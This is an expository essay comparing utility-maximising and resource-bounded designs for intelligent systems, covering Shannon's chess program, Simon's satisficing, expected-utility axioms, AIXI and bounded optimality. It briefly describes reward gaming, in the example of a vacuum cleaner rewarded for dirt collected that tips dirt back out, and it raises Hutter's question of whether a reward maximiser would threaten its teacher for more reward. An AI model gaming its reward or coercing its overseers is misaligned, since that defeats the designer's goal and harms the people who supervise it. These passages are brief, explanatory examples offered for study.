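# Resource-bounded reasoners and utility maximisers: two ways to design an intelligent system

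## The question and the concepts it needs

Researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about what to aim for when they design an intelligent system. One tradition, with roots in economics, treats the system as an optimiser. The designer fixes a numerical measure of success, and the ideal system scores as high as its information allows. A smaller tradition, developed most fully in Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), treats the system as a reasoner that never has enough knowledge or time and whose goals change as it learns. Other theories fall between the two, keeping the measure of success but counting the system's thinking against its score. A chess program that plays against a clock can introduce most of the ideas in the dispute.

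### A chess program with a clock

Chess involves no chance and no hidden information. Shannon (1950) explained in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that every position is therefore a win for White, a win for Black or a draw with correct play. If a won position has the value +1, a drawn one 0 and a lost one −1, the best move is any move that leads to the highest value available. A machine could find it by listing every continuation to the end of the game and working backwards.

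Shannon also calculated how long it would take to search every possible game. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move and one reply give roughly 10³ possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. He wrote that at a millionth of a second each, the first move would take over 10⁹⁰ years, though his figures give closer to 10¹⁰⁶. Hsu (2025), in *Computer Chess Programming as told by C.E. Shannon in the year 1950*, estimates that modern machines are about 10⁸ times as fast as Shannon assumed, which reduces the exponent by eight. A table with the right move for every position would need about 10⁴³ entries.

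Shannon therefore proposed a program that plays "tolerably good" chess. It scores a position by a rough formula: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and for mobility. It looks a few moves ahead, assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that lowers the score most, and plays the move that leads to the highest score under that assumption.

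The clock in tournament chess changes what counts as a solution, because a program must choose good moves within the time allowed. A program that searched the whole game would choose the right move, but Russell and Subramanian estimate in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time.

### Agents, utility and reward

Russell and Norvig, in the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, define an *agent* as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. They offer the term as a tool for analysis. A pocket calculator fits the definition, but calling it an agent doesn't help anyone understand it. The chess program perceives the opponent's moves and the clock, and its *actions* are its own moves. An *outcome* is a way things may turn out, here a win, a draw or a loss. A *utility function* assigns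 a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes.

Since an agent rarely knows which outcome will follow, decision theory has it weigh each one by its probability. The *expected utility* of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*),

where the sum runs over the outcomes *s*, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of *s* if the agent does *a*, and U(*s*) is the utility of *s*. Suppose that a program has two candidate moves. The quiet one wins with probability 0.2, draws with 0.7 and loses with 0.1. The sharp one wins with 0.5, draws with 0.2 and loses with 0.3. With utilities of +1, 0 and −1, the quiet move has an expected utility of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and the sharp move 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so an expected-utility maximiser plays the sharp move. In a last round where a draw is as good as a win, the draw also gets +1. The quiet move then comes to 0.8 and the sharp one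 to 0.4, and the choice flips although no probability has changed.

Russell and Norvig distinguish rationality, which maximises expected performance, from perfection, which would maximise actual performance and require knowing outcomes in advance. An agent can therefore play a risky move and lose without having chosen badly.

*Reinforcement learning* is the branch of AI that deals mainly with sequences of decisions. The system receives a number, the *reward*, as it acts, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in total. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every step before the end. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, lists reward functions among the equivalents of utility functions in AI. This is true of the total reward, which ranks whole histories as a utility function does. But the reward is a training signal,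 and the trained program need not contain a copy of the rule that generated the reward.

### Choosing a move and choosing a program

The formula for expected utility ranks actions, but a designer writes a program, which then produces actions at whatever speed the machine allows. Russell and Norvig distinguish the *agent function* from the *agent program*. The agent function describes the agent abstractly, from the outside, as a table of what it does after every possible history of perceptions. The agent program is the code that runs on a physical machine and generates that behaviour.

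The ideal agent function for tournament chess makes the best move at every moment, taking the clock into account. Russell and Subramanian claim that no program on a personal computer produces it, because time would run out before the computation finished. They suggest ranking programs instead. A machine with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. Only a tiny share of those play legal chess, but one or more of them must have the best expected score under tournament rules. Such a program will sometimes play a move that a longer search would reject, but the designer could not have installed a better one. They use the term *bounded optimality* for the property of being the best program for a given machine and environment, as measured by a given utility function.

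### Three things that "maximises utility" can mean

The statement that a system maximises expected utility may describe its behaviour. An observer looks at the system's choices, finds a utility function and probabilities that fit them, and concludes that the system acts as if it were maximising. Economists commonly use the phrase this way, a usage Naudé traces to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility. Economists infer preferences from choices, so they don't need to know how the chooser decides. The description is uninformative, though, if the observer may pick any utility function, because even a falling stone maximises a function that assigns 1 to the history that actually occurs and 0 to all others.

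The same words can instead describe the standard by which the designer judges the agent. Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. The textbook example from Russell and Norvig is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its only rule is to suck if its square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Suppose the designer awards one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean. No other agent then has a higher expected score, although nothing in the program refers to points. If the designer also deducts a point for every movement, the same program does badly because it keeps moving between two clean squares. The designer can also choose a poor standard. If the designer awards points for the amount of dirt collected, it is rational for the machine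 to tip the dirt back onto the floor and collect it again.

The claim may instead be about what happens inside the machine. It stores a utility function, estimates probabilities, uses both to calculate the expected utility of each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Shannon's program comes close to this, although it assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would average over the likely replies. The program's internal score also differs from the designer's standard. It maximises a weighted count of pieces, but the tournament is scored by wins, and a program can capture a queen and then lose by checkmate.

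Many disputes depend on which of these meanings a writer has in mind. Suppose one researcher argues that every competent system ends up maximising utility, and another answers that her system contains no utility function. Both can be right if the first means how an observer could describe the system's behaviour and the second means its internal machinery. The confusion matters most for safety. People who fear a machine that pursues one stored goal whatever the consequences are worried about its internal machinery, and a theorem about how to describe consistent choices does not establish that the machinery is there.

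### Simon's dissent

The objection to maximising as a model of real choosers goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist, political scientist and founder of artificial intelligence. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon started from the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows his options, has a stable ranking of outcomes and can compute which option will get him the best outcome he can reach. Simon pointed out that such a chooser must attach a definite value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes, and know what each option will lead to, or at least the probability of each result. The theory leaves no room for unforeseen consequences. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people carry out these computations in choices of any complexity. He acknowledged that his own alternative rested on common experience and "casual empiricism", and he did not claim that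 people always choose as it describes.

In the alternative, the chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and the line between them is the *aspiration level*. The chooser examines options one after another and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. The aspiration level rises if satisfactory options are easy to find; otherwise it falls, or the chooser looks for options beyond those it first considered. Simon came to call this *satisficing*, and used *bounded rationality* for the general view of choosers with limited knowledge and computing power. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933‐1947)*, finds the idea already in Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*.

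Simon also used chess as an example. Sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon took two positions, looked only for lines that led to a clear win, and needed to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each. Two positions and a rough count are weak evidence, but the reduction is about 22 orders of magnitude, so it would still be very large even if the count were far off. A player who searches this way is looking for a good move and can stop after finding one.

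One could reply that satisficing is just maximising with the time and effort of searching taken into account. Simon had worked through a case of this kind, the sale of a house. Offers arrive day by day, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The lowest price the seller should accept on any day equals the amount they can expect to get if the house stays unsold that day. Suppose, for illustration, that one offer comes each day, any price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and the seller must take whatever comes on the third day. The third day's offer is $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above $15,000. Half of the possible offers on the second day are above that price, and they average $17,500. If the offer is lower, the seller waits for the third day and can expect $15,000. A seller who refuses the first day's offer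 can therefore expect $16,250 on average, so that is the lowest price to accept on the first day.

This calculation is possible only because the seller knows the distribution of offers on every later day. Simon argued that real choosers generally know neither such distributions nor the cost of finding better options, and that they often have no common scale for the different things they want. A seller without this knowledge starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts the price until one is acceptable, without calculating any probabilities. So the reply succeeds when the chooser knows the odds and costs. Otherwise, someone with fuller information can still calculate how far the seller fell short, but the seller cannot use that calculation to decide. Simon granted that showing one procedure to be more rational than another usually requires constructing a broader criterion that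 covers both. Defenders of utility functions can fairly answer that they have always offered one.

In a later paper, *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon named the two kinds of rationality under discussion. A choice is substantively rational if it suits the chooser's goals and procedurally rational if the chooser reached it by a sensible process. In *The game of chess*, Simon and Schaeffer (1992) held that only a procedural theory has anything nontrivial to offer about chess, and that playing well means using the available computing power "to do as well as possible". A maximiser who takes account of the computation a choice requires could agree. Simon's view also overlaps with an optimiser's because he counts some optimising as satisficing. In a passage that Athenarium's *Rationality, search, and satisfaction* quotes, he says that people can satisfice by finding either the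 optimum for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. Shannon's program does the former, since it solves exactly a game that stops after a few moves.

Russell and Subramanian credit satisficing with descriptive value but object that it produced no general account of how a bounded agent *should* work. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but they kept the rest of the agent's design fixed.

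Simon also remarked that experience may change the pay-off function itself, since an organism "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese", but he did not try to build this into his formal model. In Wang's design, goals normally change with experience.

### Three positions and where they part

In the maximising position, an intelligent system picks the action with the highest expected utility, and limited time and memory are an engineering problem to deal with afterwards. This became the mainstream view. Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that some early researchers wanted to imitate human thinking, but the idea that prevailed was that a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Marcus Hutter, whose model AIXI is a maximiser with unlimited computation, makes the stronger claim, quoted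 by Naudé, that every task that requires intelligence can "naturally be formulated" as maximising some expected utility.

A second camp keeps the utility function but takes into account the resources that computation uses, and asks for the best that a finite machine can do. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, recommends this target because it "would necessarily have a solution". Only finitely many programs fit on a finite machine, so at least one of them does at least as well as every other.

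The adaptive position is that a system should do its best with the knowledge and resources it has and let its goals develop with experience, without a utility function given in advance. Wang bases this position on the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources (AIKR) in *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011). NARS applies it through Non-Axiomatic Logic, which was designed for the purpose. Wang denies that minor revisions of the traditional models could produce such a theory, so he disagrees with pure utility maximisers and also with those who add the resources used in reasoning to the utility calculation.

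The two camps disagree on four questions. The first is whether real systems should approximate an agent with unlimited computation, or whether that ideal is a poor guide to design. The second is whether coherence arguments give a competent system any reason to acquire a fixed utility function. According to these arguments, an agent whose choices fit no utility function is open to sure losses. The third is which kind of system does better at actual tasks when time and data are short. The fourth is whether people can more easily keep control of a machine whose goals stay as its designers wrote them or one whose goals can change with experience.

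## The case for maximising expected utility

A designer who gives a chess program utilities of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss assumes that one number per outcome can settle every choice. The first argument for maximising expected utility is a theorem that justifies this assumption for any agent with consistent preferences.

The idea of averaging utilities is much older than the theorem. Naudé traces it to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 considered a gamble in which a casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays $2ⁿ if that happens on the *n*th toss. Each possible *n* adds (½)ⁿ × 2ⁿ = $1 to the expected payment, which is therefore infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. Bernoulli argued that people should weigh the utility of money, not the money itself. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, for example, the gamble is worth the same as a certain $4.

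Bernoulli took it for granted that a sensible chooser averages utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the averaging from conditions on preferences alone.

### From preferences to numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered preferences between *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates the four conditions, or axioms, and illustrates them with an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

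- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being equally happy with an apple and a banana satisfies the axiom, but having no view on the matter does not.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who ranks apples above bananas and bananas above chocolate must have a break-even point, a probability of getting the apple and not the chocolate at which the gamble is as good as a banana.
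- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them. Take two coins with the same bias. One gives an apple on heads, the other a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers an apple to a banana must prefer the first coin.

By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

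Chess can show where the numbers come from. Suppose a win has utility 1, a loss has utility 0, and a player is indifferent between a certain draw and a gamble that wins half the time and otherwise loses. The draw then has utility 0.5. Continuity guarantees that such a break-even gamble exists. The quiet move from the earlier example wins with probability 0.2, draws with 0.7 and loses with 0.1. By independence, the player can replace the draw with the gamble, so the quiet move is as good as winning with probability 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55 and otherwise losing. The sharp move wins with probability 0.5, draws with 0.2 and loses with 0.3, so it is as good as winning with probability 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. These probabilities are the moves' expected utilities, and the player chooses the sharp move because its probability is higher. Any lottery can be reduced in the same way to a single chance of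 getting the best outcome instead of the worst.

These utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 lead to the same choice as the +1, 0 and −1 used earlier. In general, if *u* represents an agent's preferences, so does *v* = *a* × *u* + *b* for any number *b* and any positive *a*. Mathematicians say that utility is unique up to a positive linear transformation. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so it is meaningless to say that one agent's utility of 10 is twice another agent's utility of 5. The relative spacing between outcomes does matter. If the utility of a draw rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the order of the three outcomes stays the same, but the player should now choose the quiet move, which has an expected utility of 0.83, over the sharp one, which has 0.68.

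Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent knows the probabilities. Leonard Savage extended the result in 1954 to agents who have only their own degrees of belief, which they revise as evidence comes in. A machine in an unfamiliar environment is in that position.

### Sure losses

An agent need not satisfy the axioms, but defenders of expected utility maximisation argue that an agent that violates them is open to sure losses. The best known of these coherence arguments is the money pump.

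Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, each time strongly enough to pay 1 unit for the swap. It starts with A and 100 units. A trader offers B in exchange for A and 1 unit, and the agent accepts. For another unit each time, it swaps B for C and then C for A. It now owns A again but has only 97 units. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle, and after 33 rounds the agent owns A and has 1 unit left. No utility function fits these preferences, because B would need a higher number than A, C a higher number than B, and A a higher number than C.

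An agent that violates independence can fall into a similar trap. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, but prefers a ticket that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails. The agent holds the apple ticket and pays 1 unit to exchange it for the banana ticket. If the coin lands tails, it gets chocolate, as it would have with the first ticket, but is 1 unit poorer. If the coin lands heads, it gets a banana and pays another unit to exchange it for an apple, which the first ticket would have given it anyway, so it is 2 units poorer.

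Defenders conclude that an agent that can't be exploited in these ways already behaves as an expected-utility maximiser, although critics question whether an agent that foresees the trades would make them, and whether preferences must be complete. Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, without relying on trades, that preferences must be complete and transitive to support the choice of a most preferred outcome. An agent with the cyclic preferences above, offered a choice of A, B and C, has no most preferred option because for each one it prefers another.

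### AIXI: an agent in an unknown world

The theorem shows how to combine utilities with probabilities, but not how to find the probabilities. AIXI, the maximiser with unlimited computation, joins decision theory to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which provides a method for finding them. Hutter gave an early account of AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and a fuller one in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003).

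In each cycle *k*, the agent performs an action *a*ₖ, and the environment then returns an observation *o*ₖ and a reward *r*ₖ. This continues until cycle *m*, the end of the agent's life.

If the agent knew the probability of every response the environment could give to every possible history, it could find its best action by working backwards. For each way the first *m* − 1 cycles might go, it would work out which final action has the highest expected reward. It could then find the best action in the cycle before, and so on back to the present. Computer scientists call this procedure *expectimax* because it alternates between a maximum over the agent's actions and an average over the environment's responses.

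AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to weigh hypotheses about it. Shane Legg and Hutter introduce the problem with a puzzle in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Nearly everyone who is asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers for *k* = 1 to 4, and then 58. People choose 10 because they prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits, a rule known as Occam's razor.

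Solomonoff made the rule exact. He treated every program for a fixed universal computer as a hypothesis and gave each program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Each new observation eliminates the programs that predicted something else. Long programs that fit the data keep a small weight, so the agent never rules out an explanation just for being complicated.

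Solomonoff also proved that this method of prediction works when a sequence of bits comes from some computable probability distribution μ. Let *K*(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The expected squared differences between Solomonoff's predictions and the true probabilities, summed over the infinite sequence, total at most about 0.35 × *K*(μ), give or take a constant. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that is about 350. Because the sum is finite, its terms must shrink towards zero, so the predictions approach the true probabilities.

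### The equation

AIXI runs expectimax with Solomonoff's weights in place of the known environment. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the result in one line. It is easier to read in two:

*a*ₖ = arg max_{*a*ₖ} Σ_{*o*ₖ*r*ₖ} … max_{*a*ₘ} Σ_{*o*ₘ*r*ₘ} [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] × ξ

ξ = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), over all programs *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ

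| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *k*, *m* | the present cycle and the last one |
| *a*, *o*, *r* | an action, an observation and a reward |
| *q* | a program that might be the environment |
| ℓ(*q*) | the length of *q* in bits |
| *U* | the universal computer, which runs *q* on the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards |
| ξ | the total weight of the programs that produce exactly this series of observations and rewards |
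| Σ over *o* and *r* | a sum over everything the environment might return in that cycle |
| max over *a* | the highest value that any action in that cycle can reach |
| arg max | the action that reaches that value |

The calculation starts on the right. For each possible future, AIXI adds up the rewards from now to the end and multiplies the total by the weight of the programs that have produced the past and would produce that future. It then works back from cycle *m* to cycle *k*, averaging over responses and choosing the best action at each step. The weights of the programs that match the past don't add up to 1, so they aren't strictly probabilities, but dividing them by their sum would scale every option by the same factor and leave the choice unchanged. Each program is deterministic, but a mixture of them can represent a noisy environment.

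A small example shows why the maxima and sums must alternate. Suppose that only two programs still fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so the agent gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A safe action gives a reward of 1 under both programs. A risky action gives 0 under the shorter program and 4 under the longer one. With one cycle left, the safe action has an expected reward of 1 and the risky one 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the agent chooses the safe action.

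With two cycles left, playing safe twice gives a total reward of 2. If the agent takes the risky action first, it learns from the result which program is running. With probability 0.8 it gets 0 and then plays safe for 1, and with probability 0.2 it gets 4 and repeats the risky action for another 4. The expected total is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, so the agent now begins with the risky action. It experiments because the information raises its expected reward, even though it wasn't programmed to explore. The real AIXI does this with infinitely many programs, which is one reason no computer can run it exactly.

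### What "optimal" means for AIXI

AIXI has the highest expected reward of any agent when the expectation uses Solomonoff's weights. This follows from AIXI's definition, since its equation picks the actions that maximise that expectation. Hutter compares this to statistics, where people often call a method optimal if it follows from reasonable prior beliefs.

AIXI is also *Pareto optimal*, which means that any agent that does better than AIXI in one environment does worse in another.

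AIXI's average reward does not always approach that of an agent who knew the environment from the start, and Hutter uses two imaginary environments to show that no agent can achieve this. In both, the first action sends the agent either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in will therefore choose an action that leads to hell in one of them.

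Hutter therefore proved a relative result. If some single agent approaches the best possible average reward in every environment in a class, then a variant of AIXI that spreads its weights over that class does so too. Such classes include prediction and classification problems, repeated games, and *bandit problems*, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. *Universal Intelligence* attributes this property to AIXI itself, but Hutter attributes it to the variant.

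The broadest claim is that AIXI can learn anything learnable, and that no other program would learn it in significantly fewer cycles of interaction. Hutter expects this to be true and supports it with partial results. In 2012 he still wanted stronger results to be proved.

### One scale for every agent

Legg and Hutter turned the same mathematics into a definition of intelligence. They collected definitions by psychologists and found a common core in them, that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version, in *Universal Intelligence*, is

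Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where π is the agent and the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, and *K*(μ) is again the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Simple environments therefore count for more than complicated ones.

The limit on total reward settles how the agent should weigh early rewards against late ones. The usual method is *discounting*, which multiplies a reward by a factor such as 0.95 for every cycle of delay. An agent with that factor looks only about 20 cycles ahead, and whatever the factor, some tasks require looking further. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without an adjustable discount factor, so they required the weighting of early and late rewards to be built into each environment's rewards.

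One of their examples shows why an agent must learn in order to score well. A player guesses how many of two coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, the best guess is two, which is right 81% of the time. A program that always guesses one does well only when the coins are close to fair, but a program that counts the heads can adapt to either pair.

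Legg and Hutter ranked several agents by the measure. Among agents that aren't trying to fail, one that acts at random scores lowest. IBM's computer Deep Blue plays chess extremely well, but it can do nothing else and chess has a small weight in the measure, so it also scores very low. A simple learner scores higher by recording which rewards have followed which actions and usually repeating the best action. This learner fails in an environment like a playground slide, where resting at the bottom always earns a small reward, and climbing earns nothing but lets the agent slide down on the next turn for a reward sixteen times as large. An agent that adds up the rewards it expects over its next two turns will climb. Legg and Hutter did not try to rank human beings, whose brains are largely specialised for their own senses.

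AIXI has the highest possible score because the measure averages reward with essentially the same weights that AIXI uses to choose its actions. Nobody can compute the score exactly, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the measure as a continuous scale on which systems could in principle rise with more computation and data, given the right algorithms.

### Can reward express every goal?

AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure assume that a goal can be expressed as a reward to collect. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, stated this assumption as the *reward hypothesis*: everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives.

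On one reading, the hypothesis is true but of little use. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) that if the goal is to take one fixed action in each situation, a designer can award +1 for that action and −1 for any other. But the designer must already know what the agent should do in order to write that reward function.

Bowling and colleagues treated goals as preferences between histories and between lotteries over histories. A history is a sequence of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be the increase in utility it produces. However, that reward may depend on the whole history so far, so whoever calculates it must remember all of it. Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the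 latest observation and action.

To obtain a Markov reward they added a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Place the same experience *t* in front of two histories. The difference in value between the histories must then shrink by a factor γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, which depends on *t* but not on the histories. This leads to the rule

*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*).

For instance, if two histories have utilities of 10 and 4, and *t* has a reward of 2 and a discount factor of 0.5, the longer histories have utilities of 7 and 4, so the difference falls from 6 to 3. Bowling and colleagues proved that a suitable reward function and discount factor exist if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. They also give an efficient algorithm that constructs both from the preferences. If γ is always 1, the agent maximises a plain sum of rewards. This is possible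 only if the preferences also meet a condition that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity.

Some natural goals fail these conditions. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety score at zero or above. Plan A earns 5 with a safety score of 0, and plan B earns 10 with a score of −1. The company prefers A because B breaks the safety rule. Now suppose the company flips a coin to choose between one of these plans and a cautious plan C, which earns 0 and scores +1. Mixing A with C earns 2.5 on average, while mixing B with C earns 5 with an average safety score of 0. The company now prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues found the same reversal in such constrained problems.

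The fifth axiom excludes other goals, such as doing in the second room the opposite of what one did in the first. A reward that depends only on the latest step can't reflect the earlier action. A designer can fix this by including the earlier action in the description of the present situation.

Psychologists have shown that people's choices often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that emerges when pursuing it, so erratic choices don't prove that the goal is incoherent. The theorem also holds when the preferences belong to a designer and the agent receives the reward, as is usual in practice. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who writes a Markov reward function commits the goal to all five axioms and should ask whether they suit it.

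### What defenders gain

Defenders of maximising expected utility value it as a common standard for very different tasks. Hutter describes several tasks in terms of actions and rewards. To predict a sequence, the agent guesses and receives a reward of 1 if the guess is correct. To find the lowest point of a function, it chooses the next input to try, and lower values earn more reward. Games already have scores that can serve as rewards. Once a task has this form, the same agent can attempt it and the same measure can be used to grade the result. Hibbard argues that when ethical rules conflict, a list of them may not determine which should give way. A utility function can represent the preferences behind each rule and how much each one matters, so a self-driving car that must either cross a solid line or hit a cyclist can decide which to do.

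A mathematical definition also makes it possible to prove how a very intelligent machine would behave. Hutter contrasts AIXI, which is defined almost completely, with frameworks such as Bayesian statistics, which leave the choice of prior beliefs to the user. He lists many questions about AIXI's behaviour, including whether a pure reward maximiser would learn from a teacher, want to improve itself, or threaten the teacher to get more reward. He proves that it would learn from an informative teacher. For most of the other questions he offers only a conjecture or no answer, but he argues that the theory could settle them.

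Finally, the approach separates what an agent wants from what it believes. In the formula for expected utility, U(*s*) represents the wants and P(*s* | *a*) the beliefs, and a designer can change one without changing the other. Bowling and colleagues keep the two separate by defining a goal as a ranking of histories that doesn't refer to the environment, which determines which histories are possible. AIXI divides them slightly differently, in that it always wants reward, represented by the sum in square brackets, and has to learn through ξ what brings reward. In both cases, evidence can change everything the agent believes without changing its standard of success. The separation also lets a designer reuse an agent's knowledge when its goal changes. In the earlier chess example, only the utilities had to change when a draw became as good as a win.

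## Keeping the utility function but counting the cost of computation

AIXI picks the action with the highest expected reward, but its equation leaves out the time needed to find that action, which matters for a program playing chess against a clock. In 1971 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should maximise expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". He called this type II rationality, and maximising expected utility without those costs type I. Under type II, the agent's goal stays the same, but thinking becomes an action it can choose, one that takes time and may improve its decision.

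### When thinking pays

Suppose an agent knows that action A is worth 10. Action B is worth 14 with probability 0.3 and 7 with probability 0.7, and the agent could find out which by thinking for longer. B's expected value is 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 7 = 9.1, so an agent that has to act at once should take A. If it thinks first, it has a 0.3 probability of finding that B is worth 14, in which case it switches to B and gains 4. Otherwise it keeps A and gains nothing. The expected gain from thinking is therefore 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.

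The *value of computation* is this gain minus the cost of the time. If the time costs 0.5, the value is 0.7 and the agent should think. If it costs 2, the value is −0.8 and the agent should take A immediately.

More thought is useful here only because it might change the agent's choice. If B could be worth 9 at most, the agent would learn something about B by thinking longer but could never make a better choice, so the time would be wasted.

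The value of a computation also depends partly on the later computations it enables, as noted in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which applies theories of metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) to language models. Suppose that the full analysis of B costs 1.3 but has an expected gain of only 1.2. A quick check costs 0.1. A quarter of the time it shows that B is worth only 7, and otherwise it raises the probability of 14 from 0.3 to 0.4. B's expected value is then 9.8, still below 10, so the check alone never changes the choice. But after an encouraging check, the full analysis has an expected gain of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for a cost of 1.3. Doing the check, and then the full analysis if the check is encouraging, has a net expected value of 0.75 × (1.6 − 1.3) − 0.1 = 0.125, but an agent that valued each computation separately would do neither.

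Reasoning about which computations to perform is called *metareasoning*. It is simplest with an algorithm that can stop at any time and return its best answer so far. Many chess programs search one move ahead, then two, then three, and if time runs out they play the best move from the last completed search. The only metareasoning they need is to decide after each search whether to start the next.

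### The regress

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. The agent in the example was given the figures 14, 7 and 0.3. A real agent would have to estimate them, and if estimating them took time worth 0.8, that loss would outweigh the 0.7 that thinking was worth. The agent could first ask whether the estimate is worth making, but answering that question also takes time, and so does deciding whether to ask it.

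Russell and Subramanian point out that deciding what to think about is often harder than the original problem. In chess, an agent that is rational in Good's sense would examine the series of positions that leads to the best move within the time limit, but finding that series may take far longer than examining it. Good offered a fairly simple procedure for chess that was almost practical but far from optimal, so its use can't be justified under a theory that requires the best possible deliberation for each decision.

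One response to the regress is to use a rule that takes little computation. Russell and Eric Wefald worked out parts of the metareasoning in advance, so that a program could quickly estimate how one more computation would affect its choice. This ends the regress in practice, because the program applies the rule without first calculating whether to apply it. But as Russell and Subramanian acknowledge, there is no reason to think such approximations are optimal in any sense.

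Their preferred reply is to optimise programs rather than deliberations. A designer controls the program, which generates everything the agent computes, including any computation about whether to think, so the designer can judge the whole program by its results. Deciding whether to think might lower a program's score by 0.8, for example. A crude rule is better if it scores higher across all the decisions the agent will face, and the agent never has to prove this to itself.

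In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) write that this approach shifts the decision problem from the agent to its designer, and that boundedly optimal agents are generally hard to design.

### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality makes the standard exact. A machine *M* can run a finite set of programs, *L*ₘ. When *M* runs a program *l* in an environment *E*, the result is a history of the world, and the utility function *U* gives that history a score. If the designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face, the value of the program is an average over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities:

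*V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) = Σ *p*(*E*) × *U*(the history that *l* produces on *M* in *E*).

The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value:

*l*ₒₚₜ = arg max *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all programs *l* in *L*ₘ.

Perfect rationality uses the same *U* and the same average, but takes the maximum over every agent function, including those no program on *M* can produce in time.

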